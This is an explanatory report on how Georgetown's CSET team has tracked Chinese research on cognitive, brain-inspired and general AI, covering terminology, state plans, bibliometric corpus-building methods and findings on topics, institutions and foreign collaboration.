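# China's Research on Cognitive and General AI: How It Is Tracked, What It Shows and What Is Claimed to Follow

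## What is cognitive AI, and why do analysts study China's work on it?

Cognitive AI is research that aims to reproduce human mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory, common sense and planning, in machines. Laboratories in many countries pursue it, but it has an unusual standing in China. The state has backed work joining AI to brain science since the mid-2010s, and several prominent Chinese scientists say openly that they expect this work to lead to general AI, meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Much of the English-language evidence about this research comes from one small team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation that opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. Between 2020 and 2025 the team published eight studies, based mostly on Chinese papers,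 policy documents and public statements.

### Brain-inspired, cognitive and general AI

Brain-inspired AI (类脑, literally "brain-like") borrows from the structure or workings of biological brains. A typical example is the spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses over time, as nerve cells do, instead of the continuous values used in ordinary neural networks.

Cognitive AI tries to emulate human cognition directly, with or without help from neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI uses insights from neuroscience to make AI systems perform better. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Max Riesenhuber and Daniel Chou drew this distinction in an endnote to *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in 2023. They gave large language models (LLMs) as an example of cognitive AI. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can be built without using brain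 scans.

This makes cognitive AI a very wide category. If it includes LLMs, it includes most of the world's leading AI work, and it would be unsurprising to find Chinese scientists working on it. In practice, the team searched more narrowly for papers on abilities that had been hard to achieve with machine learning, such as carrying a skill from one task to another or learning from a few examples, and treated LLMs as a side category.

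The team has not always distinguished between its own terms. The 2023 study counts ordinary machine-learning papers that aim at human-like skills as brain-inspired "in a de facto sense". In an endnote, the team defends this choice by citing Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice. A one-page CSET summary puts "brain inspired AI" in brackets after "human cognitive skills", as though the two were the same. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) had already distinguished three looser uses of the term. "Inspiration by design" means running accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes on a computer. "De facto inspiration" means imitating cognition with algorithms and likening the successes to what brains do. "Inspiration by default" covers any attempt at machine intelligence, on the ground that intelligence first arose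 in brains. This last sense excludes almost nothing, so a count of Chinese "brain-inspired" papers is hard to interpret without knowing which sense the counters used.

General AI describes what a system can do, whatever its design. Hannas and colleagues listed five routes to it that appear in the technical literature:

- writing algorithms that emulate intelligent human behaviour, the mainstream approach;
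- reverse-engineering a brain;
- running something like natural selection at great speed until intelligence emerges;
- building a kind of intelligence that owes nothing to the human one;
- linking people and machines through brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer.

The BCI route differs from the others because the general ability would belong to the person and the machine together. It is on the list partly because Chinese researchers take it seriously. In China, the team surveyed mainstream machine learning, BCIs, and brain-inspired work, which it grouped with connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

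### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term for general AI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". English translators render the term as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually suggests a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can, or as "general-purpose AI", which only has to be useful for many things. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023), adds another translation, "general artificial intelligence", and says that the choice depends on context. The choice matters because a government that promotes general-purpose AI may want better chatbots and factory software, while one that promotes AGI wants a machine that matches the human mind.

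In 2022 Hannas and colleagues argued for the term "general AI" over "AGI". They thought "AGI" had become so closely associated with human intelligence that people who used it began to expect emotion, consciousness and morality from the machine, and overlooked programmes that aimed at broad problem-solving by other means. They said Chinese word order avoids this problem. In the Chinese term, "general" modifies "artificial intelligence", so the term means AI that works broadly, perhaps below or above human level, whereas in "artificial general intelligence" it modifies "intelligence" and implies the human model. They reported that usage in hundreds of Chinese documents supported this reading.

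Three years later Hannas and Chang took a different view. In a late 2025 interview, reported in Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they said that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese, and that both sides have the same goal. They also gave the term's history. The AI researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as a name for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misread the acronym "GAI". This history weakens the argument from grammar, because if Wang coined the Chinese term for the same idea, its word order cannot show that Chinese scientists have a different one.

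But it does not settle what officials mean by the term. The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide quotes, defined it in 2023 as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without mentioning human level. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview with Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). CSET translated the term there as "general purpose AI", arguing in a note that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI and not AI that resembles human cognition. Yet resemblance to people is central to Zhu's own account, in which he says general AI must align with human logical thinking and presents a test for it modeled on developmental tests for infants.

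The dispute resumed in March 2026, when China's new five-year plan called for exploring development paths to 通用人工智能. Readers of a forum thread titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* soon argued over whether the phrase meant AGI. The translation "general AI" is useful because it leaves the meaning open until the context makes it clear.

### The brain project and the 2017 plan

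Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), trace official interest in brain science and cognition to a 2006 national science plan, well before AI became a state priority in its own right. They say the China Brain Project was approved in March 2016 and, quoting the Shanghai neuroscientist Pu Muming, describe it as a 15-year effort that gave brain-inspired AI priority over other approaches.

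The project itself did not start until September 2021, after six years of preparation, according to Lu's *China Brain Project*. Its first phase had 59 projects and about 3.2 billion yuan. Its organisers call the design "one body, two wings". The body is the study of how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are the treatment of brain disorders and the development of brain-inspired technology. Of the five research directions Lu lists, only one covers brain-inspired computing and brain-computer intelligence. The others are the principles of cognition, cognitive disorders, brain development in children and adolescents, and technical platforms. The project is therefore a neuroscience and medical programme at least as much as an AI programme, and counting its whole budget as spending on general AI would be a mistake.

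The New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council released on 20 July 2017, is far broader. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it covers areas from driverless vehicles and service robots to elderly care, courts and national defence. The State Council aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Brain-inspired computing and hybrid human-machine intelligence are two of the plan's eight fields of basic theory, alongside others such as swarm intelligence and quantum computing.

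Two phrases from the plan recur throughout the CSET studies. One is "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), which the State Council said in the plan's opening paragraph that China should build. Hannas and Chang infer a connection to a scenario familiar from writing on AI safety, in which the country that leads early uses its AI to make better AI until no other country can catch up. The phrase appears again in the plan among calls for long-term support of frontier research and more original innovation, where an economist could read it as ordinary industrial strategy.

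The other is 混合, which the CSET team translates as "merge" and DigiChina's translators as "hybrid" or "blended". CSET's first study, in 2020, found the word used both figuratively and literally. Figuratively, it means AI that works more easily with people, for example by supporting their decisions. Literally, it means erasing the differences in how AI and the brain operate and interact. The plan's items under this heading include keeping a human in the loop, brain-machine coordination and machine intuition. "Hybrid" fits most of them better than "merge" does. The ambition is still high, since the State Council also wanted hybrid systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

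People disagree about whether any of this makes general AI a national goal, partly because of translation. The closest phrase to "general AI" in DigiChina's English translation is "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which appears in a list of research topics. "Common" is apparently a translation of 通用.

### Learning about foreign science from public sources

The team's interest is strategic. In their 2023 study, Hannas and colleagues expected cognitive AI to help China field robots, make quicker decisions, speed up innovation and run influence operations, all with less computing power. They also thought it would raise the risks from AI worldwide. Hannas told a congressional hearing that the American government's efforts to monitor foreign science "are frankly pathetic", The Washington Times (2023) reported. Hannas and Chang wrote in 2021 that China's brain project had taken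 off in 2016 and that there had been no significant reporting on it outside China.

As a remedy, they propose open-source monitoring, which means tracking foreign science through publicly available information. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) Intelligence agencies call the wider practice open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The monitoring draws on whatever institutions make public, such as journal articles, patents, funding notices, job advertisements and speeches. One useful source on BIGAI was a 50-page pamphlet that the institute published about itself in late 2022. The approach works because scientists who want credit and institutes that want recruits have to publicize their work. The team acknowledges that it works less well for anything a state prefers to hide.

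Bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of papers, authors, affiliations, citations and topics, is one technique within open-source monitoring. If an analyst gathers several hundred Chinese papers on spiking neural networks, the authors' addresses show which institutes do the work. Recurring names point to the leading groups, the acknowledgements often identify the funders, and citations give a rough idea of whose results other scientists use. No single paper would reveal this. However, the counts depend heavily on which papers are included, which specialists decided by judgement in the 2023 study, so it helps to check the results against other sources. For its work on BCIs, CSET's *Key Takeaways* reports close agreement between the bibliometric results, data the team had mined separately from the internet, and China's own tally of its leading researchers.

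### The authors and their studies

Most of the team's leading figures came to AI from languages and intelligence work. According to CSET's profile *William Hannas*, Hannas began his career on submarines and breaking foreign ciphers, then earned a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics. He later monitored Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise and joined the agency's Senior Intelligence Service. According to the profile *Huey-Meei Chang*, Chang studied mathematical statistics, worked as a data analyst at a biomedical institute in Taiwan, and taught Chinese document analysis at US government agencies for 12 years before joining CSET in 2019. Riesenhuber is a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown, and Chou is a CSET data scientist. The team's other co-authors have changed over time.

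These backgrounds suit the work of finding and reading Chinese sources that few Western AI researchers could read. They are less obviously suited to judging whether a paper advances machine learning, so the team relies on specialists for that. The team also has a stake in finding something worth watching in public sources. In 2020, 2021 and 2023, its members recommended a national body to monitor foreign science through open sources, and they presented the 2023 study partly as a demonstration that such monitoring works.

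| Date | Subject | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | AI-brain research | Policy documents, 352 Chinese papers, a survey of Chinese AI scientists |
| July 2022 | Advanced AI | Profiles of some 30 organisations, drawn from public statements and research |
| May 2023 | BIGAI | The institute's public materials, staffing and research |
| July 2023 | Cognitive AI | 850 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022 |
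| March 2024 | BCIs for non-medical uses | Bibliometrics, checked against online sources |
| January 2025 | Critiques of LLMs | Views of senior Chinese scientists |
| May 2025 | AI in the city of Wuhan | Case study of one city's AI programme |
| December 2025 | Embodied AI (AI that learns and acts through a body) | State support, researchers' own accounts, a map of the infrastructure |

Valentin Weber joined as an author for the embodied AI report, which was still the latest in the series on CSET's listing in autumn 2026.

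## How is a collection of relevant Chinese papers put together?

No database has a heading for research that might lead to general AI, so before the team could count papers it had to decide which ones belonged. Analysts call the resulting set of papers a corpus. For its 2023 study of cognitive AI, CSET built a corpus of 850 papers, mostly by hand, and described the procedure in detail because it could also serve for other countries and technologies. The procedure has eight steps:

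1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and in collections of academic journals.
3. Have specialists cut the results down to the relevant papers.
4. Use details of those papers, such as their authors and funding codes, to search for more.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have specialists assess what the papers contain and how good they are.
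7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

In practice the steps overlapped, and the team threw out irrelevant papers at several points.

### Search terms and categories

The team called the abilities it was looking for "bottlenecks", and thought that better algorithms or ideas from brain science might supply them. It drew these from its earlier research, the literature on AGI and conversations with experts, and sorted them into twelve categories:

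- affective computing, which covers recognising and simulating emotion;
- applications with a human in the loop, such as BCIs;
- awareness, including self-consciousness, empathy and moral reasoning;
- brain-inspired AI that goes beyond perception;
- embodiment, including robotics;
- generative models, including LLMs;
- hardware, such as chips that imitate nerve cells;
- memory, in the sense of recalling events and associations;
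- pattern recognition learning, such as learning from a few examples or transferring a skill to a new task;
- perception, mainly vision;
- reinforcement learning and imagination, which covers planning, creativity, games and learning from rewards;
- sensemaking, which covers reasoning, causation, common sense and language.

The team also collected papers that discussed AGI as an abstract goal without tackling any of these problems.

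The categories overlap. Navigation, for instance, comes under embodiment, perception and reinforcement learning. The team put 105 of the 850 papers in more than one category, so the category totals add up to 995.

Each category then needed search terms in both languages. Some terms were the names of topics, and others were related concepts likely to appear in the same papers. A literal translation can produce a phrase that no Chinese scientist would write, so the team checked that specialists used each translated term.

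The team ran the terms through CSET's merged corpus, a large database of scholarly papers from several collections, which at the time included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals and theses. The team also searched CNKI directly through Georgetown's library, which gave it the full text of journal articles but not of theses. From the titles, it thought a higher share of the theses might have been relevant. It limited the search to papers from 2018–2022, plus a few from early 2023, to capture work that followed the 2017 AI plan.

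### From 500 papers to 850

The first searches produced about 500 papers. The team removed papers on pure neuroscience, along with studies that used AI only to analyse brain data. It also set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study. It had found 4,078 such papers by Chinese authors, only a few of which dealt specifically with AGI.

The team left out thousands of other papers because they described routine applications, such as self-driving cars, drones and teaching software. It also excluded an unusually large number of papers on recognising faces, gaits and emotions, where it judged the technology old and "the motivation more political than exploratory". It kept some of these if the technology was advanced or had more general uses.

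Keyword searches miss papers whose authors use different words. The team therefore ran a second round of searches using metadata, the information attached to a paper, such as its authors, laboratory, funding codes and citations. It says that such a search can double the number of papers found. The team lacked the resources to look up everything else that every author in the pool had written, so it used a points system to pick the most promising papers and searched for other work by their authors.

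The most important vote belonged to a subject-matter expert, a specialist who decides whether a paper is relevant and significant. The expert's approval was worth two points. A paper could earn one more point for each of the following:

- a journal ranked in the top half, using the average of two CNKI rankings;
- funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the National Social Science Fund or a national ministry;
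- citations in the top half;
- CNKI downloads in the top half.

The team adjusted citations and downloads for the year of publication, since older papers have had longer to collect them. A paper needed three points to pass. Three invented papers show how the rule works:

| Test | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approval (2 points) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Journal rank (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
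| National funding (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citations (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Downloads (1 point) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Paper A passes despite appearing in a minor journal, because the expert approved it and many people downloaded it. Paper B passes without the expert's approval because it did well on three of the other four tests. Paper C fails because it has only the expert's approval, so the rule could miss an original paper from a little-known group. Papers that failed stayed in the corpus, but the team did not search for more work by the same authors.

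About a third of the papers passed. Searching for their authors added about 130 more, bringing the total to 506 after the earlier removals. This implies that about 375 of the original 500 or so remained.

The team then looked up leading AI scientists from its previous studies, followed CNKI's subject codes and lists of related papers, and used the National Natural Science Foundation's funding codes, which can lead from one relevant paper to others with the same kind of support. As a check, it went through every issue of the Chinese journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It also collected studies that Chinese AI institutes featured on their websites.

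English-language papers by Chinese scientists were the hardest to collect. The team found many of them in the bibliographies of Chinese papers. It took others from two big AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, but only for 2021 and 2022, the years it had available. More came from a few English-language journals published in China, including one that used to be a Zhejiang University journal. Another, now called *Machine Intelligence Research*, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), a state institute for AI and brain-inspired research. If scientists tend to publish in their own institution's journal, including these journals would have raised the paper counts for Zhejiang and CASIA somewhat.

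After more pruning, the corpus stood at 850 papers. At least 344 of them, or two-fifths, came from this last group of searches.

### Matching names and institutions

English-language papers were difficult mainly because of Chinese names. A name written in Chinese characters usually identifies its owner fairly well. English-language journals print names in pinyin, the official system for spelling Chinese in Latin letters, which removes much of that information. Mandarin has about 1,280 distinct syllables counting tones, but journals normally omit the tones, leaving a little over 400 syllables to represent some 7,000 commonly used characters. The syllables *yi* and *shi* can each represent dozens of characters.

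Surnames do little to tell researchers apart, since they come from only about 200 characters. Given names hold most of the distinguishing information, but many English-language journals shorten them to initials. The BIGAI director's name, 朱松纯, is unambiguous in characters, but it can appear as "Zhu Songchun", "Zhu, S.C." or "Zhu, S."

The team could not find the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of the first authors in English-language venues, although Hannas has written a book on Asian writing systems. Such failures can distort a count, because an analyst may treat two people with the same spelling as one, or count one person as two when a Chinese journal prints the characters and an English one prints initials. Without the characters, it is also harder to look up an author's other work in a Chinese database.

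To keep the work manageable, the team recorded only three or occasionally four authors per paper. It took the first author, the second if the two had shared the work equally, any corresponding author, and the last author, who is often the senior scientist. This gave 1,760 Chinese names out of more than 2,000 authors. For each author, the team recorded up to two affiliations per paper, or three if one was foreign. Because authors change jobs and institutions change their names, the team had to clean the 2,943 entries, which reduced them to 370 Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones.

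Most of this work can be avoided by using software if the question is simpler. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in science, sorts papers by their first and last authors. The first group contains papers where either author is at an institution in China. The second contains papers where neither is, but at least one has a name classified as Chinese in origin. In a sample of 48,129 papers, 28.9 percent fell into the first group and 11.5 percent into the second. A classifier can recognise "Zhu, S." as a Chinese name without identifying which Zhu it is. That is enough to estimate how much Chinese scientists contribute to a field, but not to find its leading researchers, which was one of the CSET team's aims.

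After sorting out the names, the team used authorship patterns and the papers' content to identify leading scientists and institutions. It also relied on its own view of how exploratory the papers were when it concluded that China's effort to develop general AI is genuine.

### Two experts in the BCI study

The points system in the 2023 study relied on one specialist's verdict. For *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), Hannas, Chang and colleagues had neurotechnology specialist Jennifer Wang and Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber judge papers independently. Wang and Riesenhuber decided whether each paper showed an actual or potential use of BCIs to improve mental abilities, beyond restoring a lost function.

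The line is hard to draw because most BCI technology began in medicine. A better electrode for paralysed patients might later help healthy people to control a computer, so excluding all medical research would have left out much of what the team was looking for. Web searches for "brain-computer interface" returned millions of results, while "mind uploading" returned a manageable number but missed useful material, so the team combined general terms with specific ones. For academic papers, it searched only for "brain-computer interface", in both languages, and found 1,562 papers from 2020–2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution.

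| Stage | Papers found | Papers kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1,562 | 106 | 106 |
| Papers gathered separately | 35 | 35 | 141 |
| Searches based on key authors | 473 | 370 | 511 |
| Searches based on the new papers | 244 | 173 | 684 |
| Chinese-language work by 30 prominent authors | 25 | 25 | 709 |
| Final review of the whole set | – | 46 removed | 663 |

The key authors in the third row were 48 scientists the team knew from previous research and another 28 who had written at least two of the first 141 papers. The next round began with the 370 papers this search had added. The team looked for co-authors and cited references of the 47 that at least one expert had rated highly relevant. It also looked for other work by the people who wrote another 214 that both experts considered on topic. Only one expert supported the remaining 109, which the team kept but did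 not use to find more papers.

Hannas and colleagues report that the experts rejected 93.2 percent of papers in the keyword round but only 21.8 percent in the round based on key authors. This comparison overstates the advantage of searching by author, because the standard was looser in that round. A paper needed approval from both experts in the keyword round, but in the author round it stayed in unless both rejected it. Under the stricter rule, at most 261 of the 473 papers in the author round would have been kept, a rejection rate of at least 45 percent. Searching by author was still much more efficient than searching by keyword.

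Using two judges also revealed that qualified people disagreed quite often about which papers belonged. The 109 papers made up nearly 30 percent of those kept in that round.

The team then ran the same keywords through a patent database, counting a patent as Chinese if at least one inventor or owner had a Chinese affiliation. The search returned 346 patents, and 114 remained after review. These 114 patents and the 663 papers made a total of 777 records.

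Institution names also needed cleaning. The papers' first authors listed 280 different affiliations, which the team reduced to 129 by grouping departments and laboratories under their parent organisations. A large university may therefore rank highly because papers from its many small groups are counted together.

### Simpler keyword searches

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method in *China's Embodied AI*. They searched titles and abstracts for "embodied intelligence", "embodied artificial intelligence", "embodied AI" and two Chinese equivalents. The search covered CSET's merged corpus and CNKI from January 2022 to September 2025. They kept papers with at least one Chinese affiliation and removed duplicates. Their description of the method mentions no expert review and no second search based on authors.

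Anyone with access to the same databases could repeat this search, which is an advantage. But it measures how often scientists use a phrase, so it would miss a paper on teaching robots to grasp objects if the paper never described the work as "embodied", and it would count a paper that mentioned embodied AI once in its abstract.

The team's first study used a method somewhere in between. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) began with about 22,000 Chinese-language articles on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and BCIs, published between 2010 and 2019. Tighter searches and hand-checking left 561 on brain-inspired AI. The team then took 2,191 keywords from those papers, discarded any that were too general, and assigned each of the rest by hand to one of ten research problems, such as planning or episodic memory. Removing the papers without a useful keyword left 352.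 The team did not search for other work by the same authors, a step it says typically doubles a corpus, but it added that step in 2023.

### Hand selection and automated classification

Elsewhere at CSET, data scientists have taken the opposite approach and trained software to sort papers. *New features*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that keyword searches are unreliable because vocabulary changes and important terms are easy to miss. It adds that experts can sort a few dozen papers by hand, but not the millions in a global database.

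Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, describe two ways of automating the work. For cybersecurity, they trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of papers that scientists had already labelled by subject when posting them online, then applied it to CSET's collection of more than 260 million publications. For papers on computer chips and on developing LLMs, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They prompted it first to summarise a paper's title and abstract in a sentence, then to use that summary to classify the paper as being about LLM development, chips or neither.

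People still had to label a small set of papers to develop the prompts, and a larger random sample to measure how often the software goes wrong. In that test, 80 percent of the papers the cybersecurity model selected were relevant (a precision of 0.80), and it found 75 percent of the relevant papers (a recall of 0.75). The model selected 507,828 papers published since 2010. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 100,000 of the selected papers are irrelevant, and the model missed about 135,000 relevant ones. No comparable error rates exist for the 850 papers in the cognitive AI study. The team offered its spreadsheet and papers for inspection, but acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgements behind them.

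ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard last updated in August 2026, uses automated classification. It shows more than 130,000 English-language articles on LLMs between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Aiken and colleagues had found only 58,764 papers on LLM development since 2010. The difference probably comes from newer data and a broader definition of the topic, so automated counts also depend on people's choices.

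Software can apply the same test to every country. The almanac shows, for example, that 19 percent of English-language articles on autonomous systems have authors at Chinese institutions and 18 percent have authors at American ones. The cognitive AI study cannot make such a comparison because the team built no equivalent American corpus.

But the almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and warns users to interpret the figures for China especially carefully. CSET's merged corpus included CNKI for the 2023 study, but CNKI was no longer among the corpus's six sources in December 2024. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of finding AI papers and recommended a trained classifier, but only for papers in English. The team's studies start with Chinese-language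 keyword searches, but that paper did not test such searches on Chinese papers, so their accuracy is unknown.

Hand selection therefore makes up for the main weaknesses of the automated counts. Analysts who read Chinese can find work that never appeared in English, follow a scientist from one paper to the next, and tell an ambitious project from a routine one that uses the same vocabulary. But the resulting corpus is small, takes a lot of work to update, and leans towards scientists the team already knows.

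In 2023 the team wrote that its approach was not sustainable and needed to be combined with automation. CSET has since begun Project ATLAS. Its *Letter from the Director* (2026) says the project uses LLMs to extract metadata from research papers and organise the global scientific literature. LLMs can read both Chinese and English, so they could take over much of the sorting, provided that CSET can still obtain the Chinese papers.

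## What do the studies find about topics, institutions and money?

The 850 papers CSET gathered for its 2023 study cover all twelve of its categories, from emotion recognition to chips that imitate nerve cells. Another 61 papers discuss AGI only in general terms. The team's main conclusion was that Chinese scientists are working on every area thought to support general AI.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the team had searched for each category by name. China publishes a huge number of AI papers every year, so finding none on memory or reasoning would have been surprising. The relative sizes of the categories would be better evidence of priorities, but the team explained only one difference, a peak in "pattern recognition learning", which includes learning from a few examples. That peak is partly due to the team's decision to keep papers on recognising faces, gaits and emotions.

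For their study of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), Hannas and colleagues had two specialists sort 663 papers and 114 patents by technique and use. Most of the papers rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up brain signals through electrodes on the scalp. Far fewer involve implants, which usually require a neurosurgeon. Many of the EEG papers use machine learning to get more information from a weak, noisy signal. Compared with BCI research worldwide, an unusually large number of the papers try to detect emotions. Nine papers discuss ethics.

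### Changes over time

The team's 2020 sample contained 352 papers on ten topics, with an average publication date of 2016. The 2023 corpus contained 850 papers, with an average date of 2021. These figures do not by themselves show that Chinese research on general AI more than doubled in five years.

The figures cannot support that conclusion, because the team collected the two sets in different ways. The 2020 sample, which CSET calls "machine-generated", covered ten years of Chinese-language articles. Specialists helped to choose the 2023 papers, which cover about five years and two languages. Only the 2023 study included a second search based on details such as authors' names. The team says that such a search can double the number of papers found, so it alone might have raised the 2020 total to around 700. To measure growth, the team would have had to apply the same search and standard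 of relevance to every year. It claimed only that the two studies were consistent.

For their embodied AI study, Hannas and colleagues used one set of search terms for the whole period from January 2022 to September 2025. The number of papers rose briefly in the first quarter of 2023, began a continuous rise in the next quarter, and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 were incomplete, so they don't show whether the jump lasted.

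The team says the brief rise in early 2023 coincided with the appearance of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai. But its own timeline puts the founding of the Beijing centre in November 2023, too late to explain papers from the first quarter.

The 2025 jump is also hard to interpret. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time. Papers published between April and June would mostly describe work begun before that report. Some of the increase may come from scientists using a newly favoured phrase for research they were already doing. However, the steady growth since 2023 suggests that interest was rising anyway.

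### People and institutions

The cognitive AI papers have more than 2,000 authors. Of the 1,760 Chinese authors that CSET recorded, 245 appear on at least two papers, 32 on at least five, and ten on at least seven. Five of those ten work at CASIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, and three at Peking University. The ten include Huang Tiejun, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zeng Yi, who models the brain at CASIA.

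The team concluded that China has a broad base of talent in this area, but 86 percent of the recorded authors appear only once. This could mean that the field is large, or that a fairly small core of specialists works with many students and occasional collaborators.

The table shows the most productive of the 370 Chinese institutions in this study, and the leaders in the two later studies.

| Rank | Cognitive AI, 2018–2022 | Papers | BCIs, 2020–2023 | Papers | Embodied AI, 2022–2025 | Papers |
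|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peking University | 153 | Tianjin University | 95 | Tsinghua University | 43 |
| 2 | CASIA | 152 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 55 | Peking University | 26 |
| 3 | Tsinghua University | 139 | Tsinghua University | 52 | Zhejiang University | 17 |
| 4 | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 33 | Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 16 |
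| 5 | Zhejiang University | 61 | Fudan University | 29 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 15 |
| 6 | Suzhou University | 45 | South China Normal University | 29 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 |
| 7 | Nanjing University | 41 | Hangzhou Dianzi University | 27 | University of Science and Technology of China | 15 |
| 8 | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 40 | Kunming University of Science and Technology | 26 | Beijing Institute of Technology | 13 |
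| 9 | BIGAI | 39 | Beijing Institute of Technology | 25 | Tongji University | 13 |
| 10 | Dalian University of Technology | 38 | National University of Defense Technology | 24 | China Unicom | 11 |
| 11 | Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology | 36 | Hebei University of Technology | 23 | Sun Yat-sen University | 8 |
| 12 | Beijing University of Technology | 35 | South China University of Technology | 22 | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 7 |

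The numbers can be compared within each study but not between studies. The BCI study, for example, counts each paper only for the first author's institution, while the cognitive AI study can count one paper for several institutions.

Seven of the twelve leading institutions in cognitive AI are in Beijing. CSET says that five of them, including BIGAI, account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the corpus. That figure is the sum of their five totals, so if any of the five wrote papers together, those papers are counted more than once and the true share is lower. Beijing would still lead, because Peking University, CASIA and Tsinghua each have more than twice as many papers as Zhejiang University, the leading institution outside the capital.

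Chinese AI research in general is less concentrated in Beijing than cognitive AI research is. In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues ranked institutions by the number of AI papers they published in Chinese-language journals in 2020. Six of the top 20 were in Beijing, and the rest were spread over seven other cities. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249 papers, which surprised the team, and two other Wuhan universities made the list. None of the three is among the leaders in cognitive AI. Either cognitive AI research is concentrated in Beijing, or the team was better at finding it there.

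The 2022 study had also named 20 organisations that seemed to be pursuing general AI, judging mainly by their public statements. When CSET checked them against the 2023 corpus, 17 appeared, averaging 25.2 papers, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The team saw this as confirmation that it had picked the right organisations. The result partly supports that conclusion, but the team had also searched for papers by scientists it knew from earlier studies, which favoured these organisations.

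BCI research has a different geography, with only three of the top twelve institutions in Beijing. Tianjin University leads with 95 of the 663 papers, and its vice president, Ming Dong, is an author of 62 papers in the corpus. Hannas and colleagues compared their list of authors with the winners of the Huanao Award, a Chinese prize for BCI research. Of the 15 working scientists who won it in 2023, 13 had written papers that the team's specialists selected. This comparison is better evidence than the check on the 20 organisations because the prize-givers and the specialists used separate criteria.

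Patents produce another order. South China University of Technology, twelfth by papers, comes first with 26 of the 114 patents. Tianjin University has six.

In embodied AI, nine of the twelve leading institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai. The whole list adds up to only 199 papers in almost four years. Hannas and colleagues note that China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications group, is the only company among the top 25 institutions. Many other companies published a few papers each. Beijing's Haidian District alone has 297 embodied intelligence companies, so the ranking is a better guide to universities than to the robot industry.

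### Foreign involvement

Of the 850 papers on cognitive AI, 66 have an author with an American affiliation and 18 an author with a British one. Australia and Singapore have 11 each, Canada seven and Japan five, and four other places have one each. These add up to 122, so at most about 14 percent of the papers have a foreign affiliation. The figures leave out 13 papers by authors at the Chinese offices of multinational companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

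The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) accounts for much of the American involvement. It appears 28 times among the authors' affiliations, while no other foreign institution appears more than six times. CSET attributes this to BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, who ran a research centre at UCLA for 18 years until 2020.

The team concludes that foreign contributions support China's research but do not drive it. The data back this up for co-authorship, but an affiliation shows only where someone worked when a paper came out, not where they trained or whose methods they used. The team itself says that most Chinese scientists active in this field have worked abroad or will do so.

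The BCI study has similar results. American scientists contributed to 50 of the 663 papers, British scientists to 21 and Russian scientists to 20, though the team regards the Russian figure as an anomaly. The University of California, San Diego, was the most frequent American partner, with 16 papers. Four of the 50 American collaborations involved the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of civilian universities with close ties to the Chinese military. Chinese institutions produced about 84 percent of the 663 papers on their own.

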